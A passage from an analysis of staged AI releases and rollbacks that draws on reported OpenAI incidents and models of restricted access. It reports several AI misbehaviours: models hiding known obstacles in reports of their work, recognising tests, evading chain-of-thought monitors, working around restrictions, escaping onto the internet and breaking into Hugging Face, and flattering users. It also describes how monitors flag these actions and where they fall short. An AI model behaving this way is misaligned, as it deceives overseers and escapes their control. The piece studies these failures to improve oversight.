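| Subject | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially of agents' work | Similar |
| Reporting on its own work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
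| Signs of recognising a test | More |
| Evading monitors that read its chain of thought | Better in some tests |

The summary also mentions that OpenAI changed how readily both new models refuse high-risk requests, after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

All of these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market, so they support only an indirect argument about the shelved GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 was worse than GPT-6 at staying within scope, and GPT-6.2 is about as good as GPT-6, then GPT-6.2 has improved on GPT-6.1. That is plausible, but assumes that OpenAI judged all three models on similar tests.

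The evidence on reporting is less favourable. GPT-6.1 failed partly because of how it described its work. GPT-6.2 is in one respect worse at describing its work than the model it replaced, though it may still be better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception", which appears to mean hiding obstacles.

"Similar to GPT-6 Astra" is also a modest standard because of that model's supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation. The higher rate of test recognition makes an equal score less reassuring. thezvi goes further and takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground, based on his prediction, not a measurement, that tests will become more misleading and tasks harder over time.

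OpenAI's case for release rested partly on controls around the model. The company expanded its monitoring and planned to reduce refusals of cyber requests only for the approved Daybreak Red group. Reducing refusals would fall under the second step of the procedure, which would require repeating the jailbreak tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement. One danger the system card describes at this level is a model giving researchers misleading accounts of their experiments. A tendency to leave out known obstacles is therefore more worrying in this model than in a weaker one.

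OpenAI could have made the decision much easier to judge by publishing the scores of all three models on the two points that stopped GPT-6.1, along with the score it required.

### The long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily withdrawn a model from its own employees. The model could work alone for long periods, and it often looked for ways around restrictions instead of stopping. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI resumed limited internal use after addressing the weaknesses involved.

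OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. It also helped users see what the model had done. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

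Testing the monitor by replaying real failures is a sensible condition for restoring access. But the set of failures was small, and a monitor built after an incident should be expected to catch that incident. The pause also leaves the final decision to a user who wants the task finished and may start dismissing alarms after the first few false ones.

Restoring access only to employees still leaves people outside the company at risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, compares failures during internal use to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not aboard. A day after disclosing the pause, OpenAI reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Internal use therefore needs entry conditions and rollback triggers as much as any later stage does.

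### Rolling back

#### Triggers and speed

A rollback trigger works best if it leaves little to decide once it is met. The bank could commit to withdrawing the new branches' access the same day it confirms a single leak to a customer. It could also suspend the assistant whenever the filter has been off for an hour, or whenever reviewers find fewer than half of the planted leaks. The last two rules apply even if no incident has been reported, because the bank has lost its means of noticing one.

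OpenAI has published figures for how long some parts of a rollback take. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a system called Control Room can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

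These times are short for one training run, but in a public product with 10 million tasks a day, users would complete about 125,000 tasks in 18 minutes. The figures are also for misconduct that a monitor can recognise. OpenAI took a weekend just to recognise GPT-4o's flattery.

OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That would have left ample time to act, although OpenAI designed the monitors knowing what had happened.

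Automating shutdowns could remove the delay of waiting for a person to act. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI told two members of Congress it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities". False alarms can also trigger an automatic shutdown, so it is better suited to ending a single suspicious session than to shutting off a service that thousands of companies use.

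Restarting also takes much longer than stopping. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Bloomberg (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

#### Customers who depend on the model

Each time access is widened, it becomes harder to withdraw later. If a bank takes the assistant away from 50 clerks, they write letters by hand for a week. Once every branch relies on it, the bank may no longer have enough staff to do that, and its managers will want more proof before they switch it off. This is a reason to agree on what would trigger a withdrawal while few people have access.

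A developer can make withdrawing a model less disruptive by keeping the previous one available, as Anthropic did with its other models when it suspended Fable 5. Customers should test their systems with the older model beforehand, since a program that relies on the new model's abilities may fail with the old one. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database can do more damage than one that finishes, so the developer could let it complete or reverse its current step under supervision, unless that step is the problem.

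A rollback stops new use but doesn't undo earlier results. Letters written with the model may already have reached customers, and faulty code may be running in other companies' products. The developer's plan should therefore cover how to trace affected work and warn people, which requires keeping records long enough to do both.

#### Published weights

A developer cannot roll back weights that others have downloaded, because it no longer controls the copies. In the step-size rule, *k* has no upper limit because anyone can run the copies for years and no trigger can end the stage.

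OpenAI (2024) gave this as a reason for offering GPT-3 through an API. In the same comment to a US agency, it said that it had not observed "significant misuse effects" from GPT-2, which gave it the confidence to publish the full weights. OpenAI thus took the one step it could not reverse partly because it had seen no significant misuse. The stakes were fairly low for GPT-2, but a lack of misuse during a restricted stage with safeguards would not justify releasing the weights of a model that can break into well-protected systems, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

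### The case against long restricted stages

#### Defenders and ordinary users wait

A restriction delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares how quickly different groups find a substitute while a developer restricts access. In the baseline case, skilled attackers need just over a year on average and ordinary defenders about 1.4 years. If *λ* is a group's rate of finding substitutes per year, the chance that a member still has none after *t* years is:

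e^(−*λt*)

If *λ* is 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting for access after one year. An immediate release would therefore give new access to a larger share of the defenders.

This is not enough to justify release, because the rates are assumptions and, as Commey points out, opportunistic attackers with few ways to find a substitute would gain almost the full benefit of a release. The model compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to publishing weights with minimal restrictions, and each is best for some input values. The model is mainly useful for working out what a developer should measure: who is waiting for access, how soon they could get something similar, and what they would do with it.

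The same model shows how long a head start for selected defenders has to be. The head start succeeds if they deploy their protection before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the defenders' rate of deployment and *τ* the length of the restricted stage in years. The first of the two events, deployment or substitution, happens before *τ* with probability 1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*), and it is the deployment with probability *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*). The chance of success is the product:

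*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The table uses Commey's rate for attackers and an invented average of three months for deployment (*μ* = 4).

| Length of the restricted stage | Chance that a defender deploys in time |
|---|---|
| 13 days | 13% |
| 3 months | 57% |
| 6 months | 74% |
| 1 year | 80% |
| No public release | 81% |

On these figures, the 13 days of limited access for GPT-5.6 and Argon were too short to protect many defenders, while a second six months would add very little protection. A developer with real data on how fast its partners install fixes could use the same method to choose a reasonable length for this period.

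Delaying a release also keeps improvements from ordinary users. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on one index of general ability and cost $4.00 per task instead of $6.24. A delay would have kept customers on the weaker, more expensive model for longer. But an early release with strict safeguards can hold up useful work. Bensinger quotes OpenAI's warning that Astra's security checks can "slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity".

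#### Rivals and open-weight models catch up

Between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had launched at a lower API price, passed Astra on the general index. A developer that holds back a model may lose customers to a less careful rival, and people who want to misuse AI can use the rival's model instead. If an open-weight model has the same abilities, restricting a hosted one prevents even less misuse.

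This argument is good for abilities that others already offer, but much weaker for defects in the model itself. A rival's product did not make GPT-6.1 Astra's reports of its own work more accurate. Users also lose less by waiting when they can use a rival's model in the meantime, so much of the loss from a delay falls on the developer. The developer can reasonably consider that loss, but should not count it as harm to the public.

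OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases but says they give it greater confidence. A decision may also be slow because the developer is waiting rather than learning. A developer can shorten a stage without weakening the evidence by raising *d*, for example by adding reviewers, or by running searches in parallel with the preview.

#### Small steps may not need staging

Most new models are only slightly more capable than their predecessors. If the old model has been in public use for months, putting the new one through every stage may seem a waste of time, especially if the developer already tests well and monitors use.

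Version numbers and capability scores are poor guides to how much a model's behavior has changed. A routine update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and GPT-6.1 Astra, released within weeks of GPT-6, did worse on honesty. A developer can save time by matching the release stage to what changed. For a small update, it could replay past conversations, repeat attacks that worked before and open the model to 1% of users for a few days, with a full review only if these checks show a change in behavior.

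The developer should also compare each version with the last one that had a full review, not only with the one before. If ten updates in a row each raised the rate of serious incidents by 10%, each would look harmless, but the final rate would be about 2.6 times the original.
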